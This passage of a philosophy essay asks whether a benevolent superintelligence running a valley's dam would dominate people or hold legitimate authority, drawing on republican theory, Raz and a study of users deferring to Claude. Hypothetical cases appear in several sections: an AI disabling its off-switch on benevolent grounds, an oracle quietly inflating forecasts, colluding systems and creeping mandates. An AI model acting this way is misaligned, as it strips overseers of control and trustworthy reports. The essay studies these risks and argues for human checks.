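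Dorothea Gädeke, a republican herself, also doubts that the mere capacity to interfere is enough for domination. In *Does a Mugger Dominate?* she argues that this idea is either far too broad or reduces to the older worry about actual interference. On her view, a mugger's opportunistic power isn't domination because it doesn't express a difference in status. Kolodny takes this as support for his own view, since a theory that requires a difference in status is already a theory of hierarchy.

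Lovett and Pettit answer the point about groups in a reply to Thomas Simpson, who had raised the same problem, and they say their answer also applies to Kolodny. Suppose a woman jogs through a park every evening, and any two of the people who live along her route could overpower her together. Lovett and Pettit deny that every such pair dominates her, even if both members would like to attack her. Each would also have to know that the other was willing, and they would need a plan, such as a place to meet. Until then, they might gain power over her but don't yet have it. By contrast, if the white customers in a café in the segregated South all knew that they would back one another in throwing out a Black customer, they dominated him even if they let him finish his coffee.

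Pettit (2026) draws the same distinction between cases where it is possible *for* an existing agent to interfere and cases where it is possible *that* an agent able to interfere will come to exist. Both possibilities are worth worrying about if they are likely, but someone already has power over you only in the first case.

This reply works well for groups, and it makes a superintelligence a clear case of domination. A single agent doesn't need to coordinate with anyone, and it would surely know what it could do. Police, courts and the disapproval of neighbours usually protect people adequately from one another, but they might not work on a superintelligence. Even if Kolodny were right that domination is everywhere among humans, the farmer would have far less protection from the machine than from the man next door.

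Pettit argues that subordination isn't the real complaint. He reads Kolodny as holding that one person is subordinate to another only if the stronger party exercises or welcomes their power, or the weaker party submits to it. Sharp's summary of Kolodny mentions only disparities and tempering factors, not this requirement. Pettit's example is Torvald and Nora, the married couple in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*. If subordination were the problem, he argues, it would be solved if Torvald had nothing but goodwill towards Nora and perhaps regretted the power the law gave him. But she would still be under that power, and the law would still need changing.

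If Pettit has read him correctly, Kolodny would object less to a benevolent superintelligence than republicans would. He might still object to one that ran the dam, even if it meant well, because it would exercise its power every day by opening and closing the gates. Kolodny also counts gratitude for the kind use of power as a form of submission, so the farmer would be submitting if she felt grateful to the machine for leaving her water on. But his theory concerns natural persons, and it is unclear whether it applies to a machine. The republican objection doesn't have this problem because Pettit holds that any agent, including a company or a state, can dominate people.

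### A permanent gap in ability

When an institution dominates people, republicans usually recommend reforming it, such as by narrowing its mandate, strengthening its overseers or replacing its officials. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, asks whether such reforms could work for a superintelligence. The paper is a preprint and analyses an imagined arrangement.

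Rost considers a fairly favourable arrangement in which a superintelligence has a constitutional mandate limited to one area, such as monitoring treaties, while human governments keep authority over everything else. These governments can override, suspend or dissolve the superintelligence, and they must regularly renew its mandate. The superintelligence also tries to do the job they gave it. Rost applies six tests from political theory and AI safety research to this arrangement and finds structural failures on four, including non-domination.

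His reason is that existing checks rely on overseers who can judge what they oversee. Legislators can tell whether a central bank has met its inflation target, and they can change its mandate. If an agent far surpasses its overseers, they may be unable to follow its reasoning, assess its performance or contest its decisions. Checks that normally back each other up would then fail together. Replacing officials or rewriting mandates would not help much, because the domination would come from the gap in ability and not from a badly designed institution.

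Rost moves rather quickly from superior ability to power. Ability gives an agent power only if it also has some way to affect people. The surgeon in the earlier example knows far more than her patient, but she can't operate on him until he agrees to come in for surgery. Still, Rost is right that the gap in ability makes any such access harder to police. He doesn't claim to have shown that the problem is insoluble. He says that Pettit's theory assumed minds of roughly equal ability, and that someone would have to work out what it means to contest the decisions of a far more able agent.

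### Limits on motives and means

One way to limit the power would be to meet Sparrow's own condition and design an AI that is unable to want to harm people. Bostrom argues that a friendly agent would have no reason to give up its friendliness, but this means only that the agent *would* not change, not that it could not. To meet Sparrow's condition, the AI's builders would have to identify human interests correctly and make the motive impossible to alter. Sparrow doubts that they could do this to a superintelligence. He also wonders whether something with such limits would be an agent at all, and he worries that its fixed idea of our interests might come to differ from our own.

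It isn't obvious that republicans should accept Sparrow's condition even if it held. Lovett and Pettit ask whether people would be safe if the powerful agent's preferences were different, and they agree that self-restraint doesn't count as an external check. By that test, an owner born incurably kind still has power. On the other hand, an agent that cannot do otherwise lacks power by Lazar's test, just as a river lacks power over the fields it floods. The power would then seem to lie with whoever chose the agent's motives, and the farmer might reasonably ask who that was and whether she had any say. Sparrow's condition also protects the interests of humanity as a whole, so it might still allow her gate to be shut.

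The council could limit the machine's means by fitting the gates with hand wheels and no electronic controls, or by installing a pipe too narrow to drain the canal. Such measures would reduce the degree and scope of the machine's power even if they didn't remove it. To remove it, the council would have to block every other way of getting the same result, including persuading an engineer to turn the wheel, and a superintelligence would by definition be very good at persuasion. If it persuaded the engineer, it could move water that the council had never authorised it to move, so its power would extend further than its authority.

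The limits would also have to hold when the superintelligence did well. Rost describes three ways a superintelligence's mandate might grow, all of which could happen at the dam. After a good first season, the council might vote to give the superintelligence the city's pumps as well. During a flood it might act outside its mandate and save a village, and few people would vote to punish it. And since releasing water also generates electricity, nobody could say exactly where water policy stopped and energy policy began. Each extension could be sensible and properly approved, yet after ten years the machine might run most of the valley. Rost thinks that rigid constitutional limits, crisis rules written in advance and an independent body to settle boundaries might help, though all of them would sometimes stop the machine from doing good.

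### Switching it off or replacing it

A power to stop the machine comes closest to what republicans want, because it would make the machine's power depend on people's continued approval. Wilson lists three kinds of control that Kolodny thinks citizens need over officials: choosing who holds office, overruling or constraining their decisions, and giving them directions that they follow. The council would need all three over the superintelligence, so it would have to be able to dismiss the machine, reverse a release of water and set next year's policy.

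These controls have to work in practice. Minsky points out that unplugging such a computer could be like cutting off the food supply, so the valley would need engineers who could still run the dam by hand. They would need to train, perhaps for a week each year with the machine off. The council would also need to notice when something was wrong, and Rost expects a large gap to destroy that ability.

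The machine would also have to allow the switch to work, and Rost considers several ways this could happen. It might value accepting correction, but ensuring it has the right values is the original problem. It might be built so that it could not resist, however clever it was, but nobody has shown how to do this for a superintelligence. It might be too weak to resist, but then it would hardly be a superintelligence. Rost also leaves open the possibility that it would see for itself that keeping people's trust helps it govern well.

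The Roman dictatorship, one of Rost's examples, shows both the appeal and the fragility of such restraint. Rome gave a dictator full authority in an emergency for at most six months. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, dealt with the crisis in sixteen days and resigned. But he needed the good opinion of other Romans, who could punish him if he stayed in power, whereas a superintelligence might not need anyone's good opinion.

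Benevolence could even be a reason to resist shutdown. *The Veto Variable* (2026), another preprint, argues that an agent with almost any goal may treat human override as a disadvantage, because it can't put a limit on the chance that people will override the goal. An agent that wanted what was good for the valley might expect its shutdown to leave the hospital without power in January, and it might be right. But if it disabled the switch for that reason, the council would have control only when the agent agreed with it.

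If the switch did work, it would greatly reduce the machine's power over the valley as a whole. Whether it freed the farmer would depend on who controlled it. An engineer who could cut off the machine whenever he liked would gain a good deal of power. Pettit suggests a "tough-luck test" for the state, in which people who lose out from a decision should have good reason to think it was bad luck under a fair system of shared control, and not necessarily the result of ill will. The decision that left the farmer's field dry might pass if she had an equal vote for the council and a way to appeal, and if the council really controlled the machine. Replacing the superintelligence would not help if the council couldn't control the new one either.

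People who can stop the agent at any time, for any reason, have arbitrary power over it. If the agent were the kind of being that republican freedom protects, it would have the same complaint against them as the farmer has against it. *The Veto Variable* notes this problem but does not resolve it.

### Several systems

Republican thinkers have long favoured a mixed constitution, in which several centres of power check one another, so a natural suggestion is to have several superintelligences. Rost mentions this possibility but analyses only a single agent. At the dam, one system might propose releases, a second operate the gates, and a third audit both, with no water released unless at least two agreed.

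For this to work, the systems would have to be unable to combine against people, or at least find it difficult. Lovett and Pettit discuss a parallel case in which three masters share a slave and it takes two of them to coerce him. If the masters lack a shared plan or don't know each other's wishes, they don't yet dominate him as a group. But if they could act together as soon as they wanted to, they dominate him already, even if all three are benevolent. Superintelligences that communicated about the river all day would probably be in that position. The council could try to keep them from communicating, but very able agents might still work out what the others would do.

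The systems' benevolence makes it harder for them to check one another. Human checks often work because a judge and a minister want different things or see things differently. Three systems with the same goodwill and nearly the same knowledge would tend to reach the same conclusion about the farmer's lower fields. They would catch each other's faults, which is valuable, but they might never stop a decision they all thought was good for her. Giving them different aims would create some disagreement, but at least one of them might then be less benevolent towards her.

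Even if several superintelligences checked one another effectively, people would still rely on machines to protect them from machines. Some republicans would accept this, because they think a person's allies can control power on her behalf. Others think she must have a share in the control herself, directly or indirectly. For them, having several superintelligences could add to the council's switch but not replace it.

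### The oracle at the dam

An oracle seems to avoid the problem, since the council votes on its answers and human engineers carry out the decisions. If the council ignores an answer, the oracle can do nothing about it.

But Pettit counts misrepresenting someone's options as interference, and Lazar counts influencing beliefs as a way of exercising power. Suppose the oracle could overstate the city's water needs by a tenth without being detected. If it did, the council would hold back more water in April, and the farmer's lower fields would go dry even though the vote was proper. This ability gives the oracle power over the council, and through the council over the farmer, even if it has never given a false answer.

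Lazar would go further, since he says Alice can exercise power over Bob even by showing him genuine evidence that changes his mind. By that standard, every good teacher has power over her pupils. The republican worry is narrower. Honest advice helps people choose without changing their options, so an oracle that could only tell the truth would not dominate anyone by telling it. The danger is the unchecked ability to mislead, including by leaving things out. For example, the council might never hear about a cheaper repair to the canal because it didn't know to ask.

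A human hydrologist could also invent a figure, but another hydrologist could check it, and the council could sue him. So the oracle's power depends largely on how well others can check its answers. The council's engineers can measure the reservoir and compare April's forecast with October's level. They can also ask for the calculations and put the same question to a separate system. The farmer could do some of this checking if the council let her consult the oracle too. Her access would also stop the oracle from giving the council an advantage over her.

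An oracle therefore still holds power, but usually less than a sovereign that operates the gates, because people can refuse its advice and someone else has to act on it. That difference could shrink even if the machine stayed the same. After ten years of excellent forecasts, the council might dismiss its hydrologists to save money. The council would still vote every April, but it couldn't tell a true answer from a false one until the water ran short.

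## Authority and the right to command

An oracle whose answers nobody can check has power over the people who rely on it, but it has no authority until they think they ought to do what it tells them. Suppose it sends a farmer a message on Monday about watering her barley. "The roots will need water most on Thursday" is advice, which she is free to ignore. "Water before Thursday and I will cut off your electricity" is a threat, which makes one of her options worse. "Do not water before Thursday" is a command if the oracle intends her to comply because it told her to.

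The philosopher Robert Paul Wolff, who thought no government could have a right to obedience, described obeying someone as "doing what he tells you to do because he tells you to do it." According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004), most theorists regard a legitimate command as a content-independent reason, one whose force comes from who issued it and not from what it requires. For example, a speed limit of 55 miles an hour applies even to a driver who would have chosen 60.

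A threat can look like a command. In an example from the philosopher David Estlund, a dictator's child gives an order, and the father's government will respond with violence if people ignore it. People comply to avoid harm, as a householder does when she hands her silver to a burglar.

Experts have what philosophers call theoretical authority, which gives people reasons to believe something, as a doctor's diagnosis does for her patient. Practical authority gives people reasons to act. A superintelligence would have theoretical authority about rivers almost by definition, but it is much less clear that it would have practical authority over anyone who lived beside one.

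"Practical authority" can describe what people do or what they ought to do. A state has de facto authority if it keeps public order and people generally obey it, because many of them, or an important group such as its officials, think it has the right to be obeyed. Its authority is legitimate if it does have that right. Drivers may obey a junta's traffic police for years even though the junta had no right to appoint them.

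Philosophers disagree about what legitimacy is. Some mean only that a ruler may rightly give orders and enforce them. Others mean that its orders create duties, so that a farmer ordered not to water on Tuesday would do wrong by watering. The most demanding view adds that she owes this duty to the ruler, which may hold her accountable for breaching it. A superintelligence might be right to close her gate in a flood without having the standing to scold her for opening it again.

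### Raz's service conception

The most influential theory of legitimate authority comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, a 2006 article, describes his subject as "the possible justification of subjecting one's will to that of another." His answer is the service conception, on which an authority is legitimate only if it serves the people under it. The theory seems made for a benevolent superintelligence, since serving people is what such an agent wants to do. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, and the encyclopedia set out its main parts:

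- The normal justification thesis: an agent normally has authority over you if you would act better on the reasons you already have by accepting its directives as binding, and trying to follow them, than by working from those reasons yourself.
- The dependence thesis: its directives should rest on those same reasons, such as the state of your crop, and not on purposes of its own.
- The pre-emption thesis: a directive replaces your own weighing of those reasons. You don't put it on the scales as one more consideration.
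- The independence condition: it must matter more that the decision is right than that you make it yourself.

Pre-emption is the least intuitive of these claims. Suppose a warehouse manager tells an employee to stack pallets by the door, but the employee thinks the far wall would be more efficient. The instruction replaces that reason, so he should not act on it, though he can still believe it and say so at the next meeting. If the pallets would block a fire exit, however, the danger still counts, because a manager's authority doesn't extend to putting people at risk.

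### The farmer's watering dates

Suppose the farmer picks the right watering date 60 times in 100 when she decides alone, and would pick it 95 times if she followed the superintelligence. Under the normal justification thesis, the superintelligence has authority over her watering because she would choose the right date more often by following it.

She might think that she could do better still by combining its judgement with her own. To see why this usually fails, assume that each watering has only two possible dates and that her mistakes have nothing to do with the machine's. In 100 waterings, they would then do as follows:

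| | Superintelligence right | Superintelligence wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Farmer right | 57 | 3 |
| Farmer wrong | 38 | 2 |

She and the superintelligence disagree 41 times, and it is right in 38 of those cases. If she always overrules it when they disagree, she is again right only 60 times. If she gives its opinion the same weight as her own and tosses a coin, she is right about 77 times. To beat 95, she would have to overrule it only in a set of disagreements where she is right more than half the time, but on average she is right in about one in fourteen. Feeling fairly sure is not enough, since she presumably felt fairly sure in many of the 38 cases she got wrong. So she does best if she stops weighing the reasons herself, as the pre-emption thesis recommends.

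Critics have called it irrational to ignore the facts of a particular case. Raz replies that people should watch for clear exceptions and otherwise follow the rule, because reconsidering every case would bring back the errors the rule was meant to prevent. If a burst pipe flooded the farmer's field an hour ago and the machine doesn't know, she should leave the gate shut.

Raz's thesis requires authority to be justified separately for each person and each subject, so it doesn't establish a general right to rule the valley. A neighbour who picks the right date 97 times in 100 has no reason to obey, and neither does a man who would do worse by obeying because he keeps misreading the messages. Raz doubted that any state has all the authority it claims.

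A superintelligence, though, would presumably outperform nearly everyone at nearly everything, so most of these gaps would close. The dependence thesis gives the farmer some protection, because the figure of 95 counts only if "right" means right by reasons that apply to her. Dates would not count as right merely because they suited the city's turbines. But people also have reasons to contribute a fair share to the common good, and a superintelligence might know better than the farmer how much water she ought to give up.

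That leaves the independence condition as the main limit on the machine's authority. The encyclopedia gives the example of Alf, whom a team of government psychologists could direct towards better friends than he would choose. It would still be better for Alf to choose. Kirby connects the condition with Raz's idea of autonomy, in which people partly create what is valuable for them through their projects, commitments and relationships. Picking a watering date contributes little to this for most people. Deciding whether to keep the farm, what to grow in her grandmother's orchard and whom to leave it all to contributes much more, and a machine that predicted her satisfaction perfectly would still have no authority over those decisions.

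It isn't always obvious which decisions people should make for themselves. A farmer who takes pride in reading the soil may regard watering as part of who she is, and be content to lose some barley by doing it herself. If the superintelligence also knew better than she did which decisions she should make herself, the normal justification thesis might seem to give it authority over that question too. One can resist this by applying the independence condition again, since choosing which decisions to make for oneself is plausibly something people should do themselves.

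### Knowing that an authority is legitimate

The example has so far assumed the farmer's figures. In practice she would have to find them out, and Kirby shows that Raz's work supports conflicting answers about whether this matters. In the 2006 article, Raz writes that "to exist authorities must be knowable," so the farmer must be able to form a reliable belief that the machine meets his conditions. He also argues that people who follow an authority remain self-reliant, because their own judgement leads them to it, just as it leads them to take advice or use a technical device. Kirby thinks this holds only if they believe that the authority is legitimate. But he also thinks Raz's account of government, on which a state may promote true ideas of the good among citizens who reject them, works only if those citizens need not believe that the state's authority is legitimate.

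If authority does not require people to believe in it, a sufficiently able and benevolent superintelligence would have authority even over people who sincerely denied it, except in matters better left to them. If belief is necessary, its authority stops where people can no longer tell that it deserves any. This second reading better fits the idea of authority as a service, and it gives the superintelligence a reason to make its record easy to inspect.

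Advice about when to water is easy to check. A crop shows within weeks whether it got water in time, and forty farms that each water five times a year produce 200 results a year. Advice to move the whole district out of barley over thirty years has no such record. Raz's theory requires people only to assess an authority's performance, not to understand its reasoning, but Rost thinks the gap in ability threatens this check along with the others. The farmer can reasonably accept the machine's authority on when to water but not on the thirty-year plan, even though its advice on both may be equally good.

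### Experts and bosses

Even a clear record seems insufficient for authority. The philosopher Stephen Darwall imagines a financial adviser whose client would do better following the adviser's instructions than investing independently. Raz's thesis appears to give the adviser authority. Yet if the client ignores the instructions and puts the money into a friend's restaurant, the adviser lacks the standing to demand compliance or call the client to account, which Darwall considers part of authority.

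Raz answers that a duty need not be owed to anyone in particular, so the client could have a duty to follow the instructions without the adviser having any right to her obedience. He could also say that the instructions are conditional recommendations, since nobody has to pursue money. Both replies save the theory by weakening its idea of authority. If a superintelligence with only this weaker authority tells a farmer not to water on Tuesday, she may be foolish to do so, and perhaps even wrong, but the superintelligence gains no right to fine her.

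Rost reports that Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the mistake of thinking that superior knowledge automatically brings legitimate authority. His objection is useful here because it applies even to a ruler who has the expertise. Robert Dahl, a political scientist, argued against rule by wise guardians on the ground that no identifiable group had shown the necessary knowledge and virtue. A benevolent superintelligence might have both, which would answer Dahl's objection but not Estlund's.

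Raz avoids the crude form of the fallacy, since he asks what the subject gains and which decisions are hers to make. But in *The Role of Authority*, Scott Hershovitz makes a similar objection to Raz, arguing that being able to play a role is not enough to give someone authority. For example, an understudy who knows every line of Hamlet better than the lead has no right to take the lead's place.

In Thomas Christiano's example, George opposes the Nazis, who ask him to run a chemical weapons factory. He accepts because he would be worse at it than any other candidate and would therefore slow production. Taking their orders helps him act on his own good reasons, so the normal justification thesis implies that they have authority over him, which is hard to believe. To avoid this result, Nathan Adams adds that an authority must be trustworthy and must recognise the responsibility that comes with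 directing others. This rules out the Nazis' authority but does little to rule out that of a benevolent superintelligence, which might be more trustworthy and conscientious than anyone else.

Even a benevolent superintelligence seems to need an answer to the question of who gave it the right to command. Lazar argues that justifying power over others takes more than good ends. Those who hold power must also exercise it in the right way, which means making consistent decisions, giving intelligible reasons, allowing challenges and being subject to dismissal for misconduct. They must also be the right people to exercise it, a standard he calls proper authority. The more an institution pervades people's lives, the more its authority should come from those people.

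Lazar's example is smartphone contact tracing during the Covid-19 pandemic. An app that fed a central database would have helped public health officials but exposed more of people's private lives. Apple and Google controlled the Bluetooth protocol that the apps needed, and they chose a decentralised system that could not support manual tracing. They may have struck the right balance, but Lazar objects that the health authorities of democratic countries should have made that decision. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022), he makes the same point about explanations, arguing that showing a decision was permissible doesn't show that whoever made it had the authority to do so.

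The farmer could make the same complaint if the firm that built the superintelligence had fixed how it weighed barley against street lighting, even if the weights were perfect. But under Lazar's standard, a superintelligence could gain the right to command if the elected council appointed it, as it might appoint a water bailiff. Its orders would then bind her because of the appointment, and its ability would be a reason to appoint it.

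An appointment to command has limits. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a commander who can give a soldier orders on the battlefield but can't tell her how much time to spend on video games off duty. According to the paper, a good superior should also take responsibility for hard decisions, but there is general agreement that AI systems are not moral agents and can't be held morally accountable. If this remained true of a superintelligence, the council would need a person to answer for the superintelligence's orders, and that person might understand very few of them.

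Individual consent is another possible source of authority. If the farmer signed a contract to follow the machine's watering dates for a season, she would bind herself, as people do with promises. The council could not bind everyone in the valley by counting their staying there as agreement. David Hume compared such reasoning to saying that a man carried aboard a ship without his consent accepts the captain's authority by staying, when he could leave only by jumping into the sea. A farmer who would have to abandon her land to escape the machine is in much the same position.

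### Whether it would need to command

A benevolent superintelligence could try to avoid commands entirely, most simply by giving advice. A farmer who ignores its advice may lose some barley, but she hasn't disobeyed anyone. Advice avoids authority as long as no one adds a penalty to the natural consequences of ignoring it.

A superintelligence could also carry out human orders, as the genie at the dam does. The council then holds the authority in the valley. When it votes that nobody above the mill may draw water before Thursday, and the machine sends out the notice, the farmer who complies is obeying the council. But this is true only while the council's order settles what she has to do. If the order were broad enough to turn the genie into a sovereign, people would be obeying the machine's own rules because they were issued in the council's name.

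The machine could also say nothing and lower the canal on Tuesday and Wednesday, so that no water reached her gate. She would then water on Thursday as surely as if it had ordered her to. On David Enoch's account, someone who issues a command intends to give another person a reason to act, communicates that intention, and intends the reason to depend on the other person's recognising that intention. Lowering the canal without explanation does none of this. Lazar borrows the term "technological management" from the legal scholar Roger Brownsword for methods that make unwanted behaviour impossible instead of punishing it. In Meta's virtual world, for instance, a four-foot boundary around each avatar prevents other users from getting close enough to molest it.

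Managing people silently avoids authority only by hiding the control. In one respect it treats the farmer worse than an order would. With an order, she would know that someone had made a decision, and she could argue, refuse or appeal. With an empty canal, she has nothing to disobey and may blame the drought. Automating the canal would not raise this problem if the council had debated the low-water days and published them, because the machine would then only be enforcing a rule that everyone knew about.

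Advice isn't always enough. Suppose the canal can supply ten farms at a time and forty want water. Each farmer would gain by opening her gate on somebody else's day, and a recommended rota would collapse once a few people did so. The valley needs a binding rota. Raz regards the ability to secure coordination as a major, perhaps the main, source of political authority. But the machine doesn't need to impose the rota, because the council can vote on the one it proposes.

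A flood is a harder case. If the water is twenty minutes away, the duty officer has no time to judge the machine's evacuation plan and can only read it out. He formally gives the order but contributes little to the decision. The council might do better to openly grant the machine authority for such emergencies, with a review afterwards, than to pretend that the officer decides. Even without that authority, the machine might be right to sound the sirens. Lazar allows that the good at stake may override the objection to unauthorised power, although the objection remains.

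### Advice that everyone follows

Suppose the superintelligence only gives advice, and after some years every farmer in the district follows its watering dates. That alone doesn't give it de facto authority on the encyclopedia's definition, which requires people to think they ought to obey. Nearly everyone takes an umbrella when the forecast is bad, but this doesn't give meteorologists authority over them.

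The difference between taking advice and being under authority shows in how the farmer responds to a clear mistake. Suppose the machine recommends opening the gate on Thursday, but her field is already under water. If she is only taking advice, she leaves the gate shut and thinks no more about it, but if she is under authority, she feels that she needs permission to leave it shut, or at least an excuse.

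Other people can turn advice into something close to a command. The bank might lend only to farmers who follow the recommended dates. An insurer might refuse to pay for a crop that was watered on the wrong day, and a court might agree that no careful farmer would have done so. The council might make compliance a condition of drought compensation. Each policy is sensible if the advice is right 95 times in 100. Together they would make it very costly for the farmer to use her own judgement, even though the machine only gave advice.

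At first the farmer would comply to avoid penalties set by the bank and the council. The machine would gain de facto authority when people began to think that ignoring it was wrong in itself, and neighbours reproached her for doing so even in years when her barley did well. The superintelligence could work against this by showing its reasons, offering several dates with the risks of each, and telling the insurer that the machine's figures were not meant as rules. But if farmers chose worse dates than the machine would, the valley would lose food in order to keep the habit of choosing.

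### Deference to present AI systems

Some people have already begun to treat much weaker AI systems as authorities, though apparently not many have. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025. Two of the paper's four authors were at Anthropic. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had Claude models read the conversations. A smaller model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger one rated the rest on several scales from "none" to "severe."

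One scale measured "authority projection," in which a user treats the AI as a source of superior or definitive guidance. It is mild when a user tells the AI that it is the expert on some topic, moderate when the user regularly tells it that it knows better than they do, and severe when the user declares complete submission to its wisdom. Severe cases occurred in more than one in 10,000 conversations. Signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, were notably more common, appearing in about one in 300.

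The researchers also sorted 539 of the conversations by the role users gave the AI, most often expert, mentor or adviser. Some users called it their master or owner and asked permission for routine decisions, while others addressed it as a god, a parent or a husband. These figures are noisy because some of the conversations involved role play, and in a good number the user was the one demanding to be called "Master," which the scale was not meant to capture. The larger model's ratings fell within one level of human ratings over 95 per cent of the time, but that is a lenient test on a scale with only four levels.

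When users handed personal decisions to Claude, it wrote complete messages for them to send or made the choice for them more often than it gave direct commands. Users asked what they should do and usually accepted the answer. Their deference didn't depend on Claude claiming any right to it, which suggests that a superintelligence could acquire authority over some people merely by answering their questions.

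Sharma and colleagues are concerned with whether people end up with false beliefs, with value judgements that are not really theirs, or with actions that go against their own values. They don't treat deference itself as harmful; patients, for example, are often right to defer to doctors. Among conversations with at least a moderate risk of these outcomes, signs that they had occurred were more common where users treated the AI as an authority. Some users sent a partner or relative messages the AI had drafted and immediately regretted it, using phrases such as "it wasn't me." The study can't show that deference caused the harm, since people in trouble may be both more deferential and more likely to make decisions they regret.

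Users also seemed to like these exchanges. In a separate set of conversations with user feedback, those with a moderate or severe risk got more approval than average. The researchers suggest that this may reveal a weakness in training AI on short-term preferences, or "a robust human desire to defer." If people do have this desire, a benevolent superintelligence would sometimes have to disappoint them to keep them in charge of their own lives. Under Raz's theory, it could let the farmer defer about watering but should be slower to tell her whether to leave her husband.

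### Human authority over AI systems

The companies that make today's AI systems intend humans to have authority over the AI. Sharma and colleagues mention that developers often generate training material from written specifications or "constitutions" that describe how a model should behave. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec, and Anthropic published a constitution for Claude in January 2026.

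The Model Spec arranges instructions in a chain of command. OpenAI's rules come first, then the instructions of developers who build products on the model, then those of users. Other text the model comes across, such as a web page or an attached file, has no authority by default. If a web page contains an order to send someone's passwords to a stranger, the model should treat the order as information about the page. As with the farmer's messages, a sentence in the imperative is a command only if it comes from someone entitled to give it.

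Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should likewise generally give the most trust to Anthropic, less to the businesses that use Claude and the least to individual users. Claude may disagree, and may refuse to take part in something it finds wrong, but it should not use deception or sabotage to stop people from overseeing and correcting it. Allowing refusal fits Earp and colleagues' view that good subordinates should be able to question or refuse unethical orders, as soldiers must when ordered to harm civilians. Both documents describe what their makers want, and training may not fully achieve it.

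These arrangements also apply Estlund's distinction to the humans who give the orders. They need not know more than the model, and on many subjects they already know less. Anthropic argues for human oversight because it is currently difficult to verify whether an AI's values and judgement are good enough to trust. The company says it aims to give Claude more autonomy as trust increases. Raz's requirement that authority be knowable leads to a similar policy, because even a perfectly reliable system would have to wait for authority until people had good grounds for believing it was reliable. A few hundred well-timed waterings might justify the council in letting the machine set the dates, but they would be poor evidence for letting it decide who should farm.

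## Esteem and the rating of human abilities

If the superintelligence picks the right watering date 95 times in 100 and the farmer picks it 60 times, anyone who sees the record, including the superintelligence, will rate her lower at this task. But rating someone low at a task is different from looking down on them, so an agent much abler than people need not look down on them.

### Two kinds of respect

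People say that everyone deserves equal respect, but also that they respect some colleagues more than others. Darwall (1977) argued that both can be true because "respect" covers two attitudes. Appraisal respect, or esteem, is a favourable judgement of someone's merits, such as honesty or musical talent, and it comes in degrees. Recognition respect means giving proper consideration to some fact about someone when deciding what to do, and accepting limits on one's conduct because of it. If the fact is that someone is a person, every person has the same claim to this respect. *Esteem, Social Norms and Status Inequality* (Porro, 2021) starts from this distinction.

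The farmer's rating of 60 is relevant only to appraisal respect, and only for her watering. The superintelligence could know the figure exactly and still answer her objections and keep her results private from her neighbours. It would fail in recognition respect if it lied to her about the canal because she would never find out, even if it thought her the best farmer in the valley.

How someone expresses a low opinion also matters. Porro cites W. G. Runciman, who held that unequal esteem is objectionable only when it comes with disrespect. An audience may boo an actor, but spitting on him humiliates him. Similarly, the superintelligence could tell the farmer that she chose the wrong date without publishing a list of the district's worst farmers.

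Contempt goes further than a low rating. Philosophers disagree about which kind of respect contempt denies. Some who think people occasionally deserve it regard it as a loss of appraisal respect, and on their view one can despise a torturer and still insist on his right to a fair trial. Whichever kind it denies, contempt is directed at the whole person, and a poor record with barley does not justify that. A hierarchy of esteem in Anderson's sense, which exalts one group and holds another in contempt, therefore requires more than accurate ratings.

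On the common liberal view, esteem should lead to admiration and nothing else. Wolff, in *Equality and Hierarchy*, quotes David Miller's example of two doctors, John and Peter. If John is the better doctor, it makes sense for people to see him when they are ill, but they should otherwise treat the two as equals. Wolff doubts that people can stop there. They may also listen more closely to John's political opinions or find him a better seat at a community event, which Wolff calls "overspill".

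### When one trait counts for everything

Porro argues that esteem can undermine equality even without a failure of basic moral respect. She compares a philosophy lecturer whose colleagues rightly think she is bad at philosophy with an unemployed person in a capitalist country. The lecturer may miss out on conference invitations, but hardly anyone outside her profession cares how good she is at philosophy. People often infer that the unemployed person is lazy and unintelligent, which Porro calls the spill-over effect. They also overlook whatever else he does, such as caring for his father, which she calls the eclipsing effect. They come to see him as less than a full member of the community.

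Porro thinks lowering someone's status in society takes a widely shared norm. A man who despises redheads wrongs the redhead he insults, but he can't lower that person's status by himself. The traits that affect status vary between societies. In Mao's China, for example, wealth brought suspicion. But Porro thinks strangers generally judge one another by a few publicly visible traits that seem to show whether someone contributes to shared goals.

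Intelligence already works partly in this way, since people admire professional success partly as evidence of it. A superintelligence would make intelligence more conspicuous, because the valley's water and electricity would visibly depend on it. Inferring many other failures from one would also be sounder than it is with the unemployed, because someone who knew less than the superintelligence about rivers would almost certainly also know less about contract law.

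This bears on an objection Porro considers, that the treatment in her cases is wrong simply because the judgements behind it are inaccurate. She agrees that they are inaccurate but denies that this is the main problem. Philosophers might underrate a good colleague, and the colleague could fairly complain, but nobody would treat her as a lesser citizen. With a superintelligence, most of the inaccuracy would disappear, but Porro's complaint would remain. People would still be wrong to infer "less than a full member" from "less able", just as they would be wrong to think Newton's understanding made him lord over others.

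The unemployed stand out partly because most adults around them have jobs. It is less clear that particular people would stand out for their intelligence if the superintelligence outdid everyone. The difference between a farmer and a professor might seem small by comparison. Being clever might even lose some of its prestige, as being quick at long division did once people had calculators.

But people might adopt a new standard of contribution, such as skill at working with the machine. The engineer who drafts the council's questions could become the most admired person in the valley, and people who never consulted the superintelligence could seem backward. If the machine were better than nearly everyone at everything they could contribute, people would have to stop judging one another by contribution or accept that nearly everyone had failed. Porro gives a good reason to stop judging people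 this way, but little reason to expect that they would stop.

### Talent without dynasties

People have always differed in talent, but these differences don't automatically produce lasting ranks. Anderson takes from Rousseau a sequence in which people who want esteem come to want others to consider their interests, and then claim a kind of authority. Those who win the most esteem build institutions to keep it and pass it on to their children. Nomadic hunter-gatherers interrupt this sequence early, with norms against boasting and ways of sharing credit for major achievements. Other societies let individuals win esteem for their achievements but insist on equal political power, which makes a lasting hierarchy between groups hard to build.

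Because talent turns up unpredictably, a group that wants to keep its high position must maintain a boundary between itself and outsiders. Anderson, following the sociologist Charles Tilly, points out that this takes work because insiders have reasons to cross it, such as falling in love with an outsider, and outsiders try to get in.

A superintelligence's lead wouldn't need guarding. Chess ratings give a way to see the difference. Under the Elo system, a player whose rating is d points lower than an opponent's should score on average 1/(1 + 10^(d/400)) points per game, counting a draw as half a point:

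| Rating gap | Expected points from 100 games |
|---|---|
| 100 | 36 |
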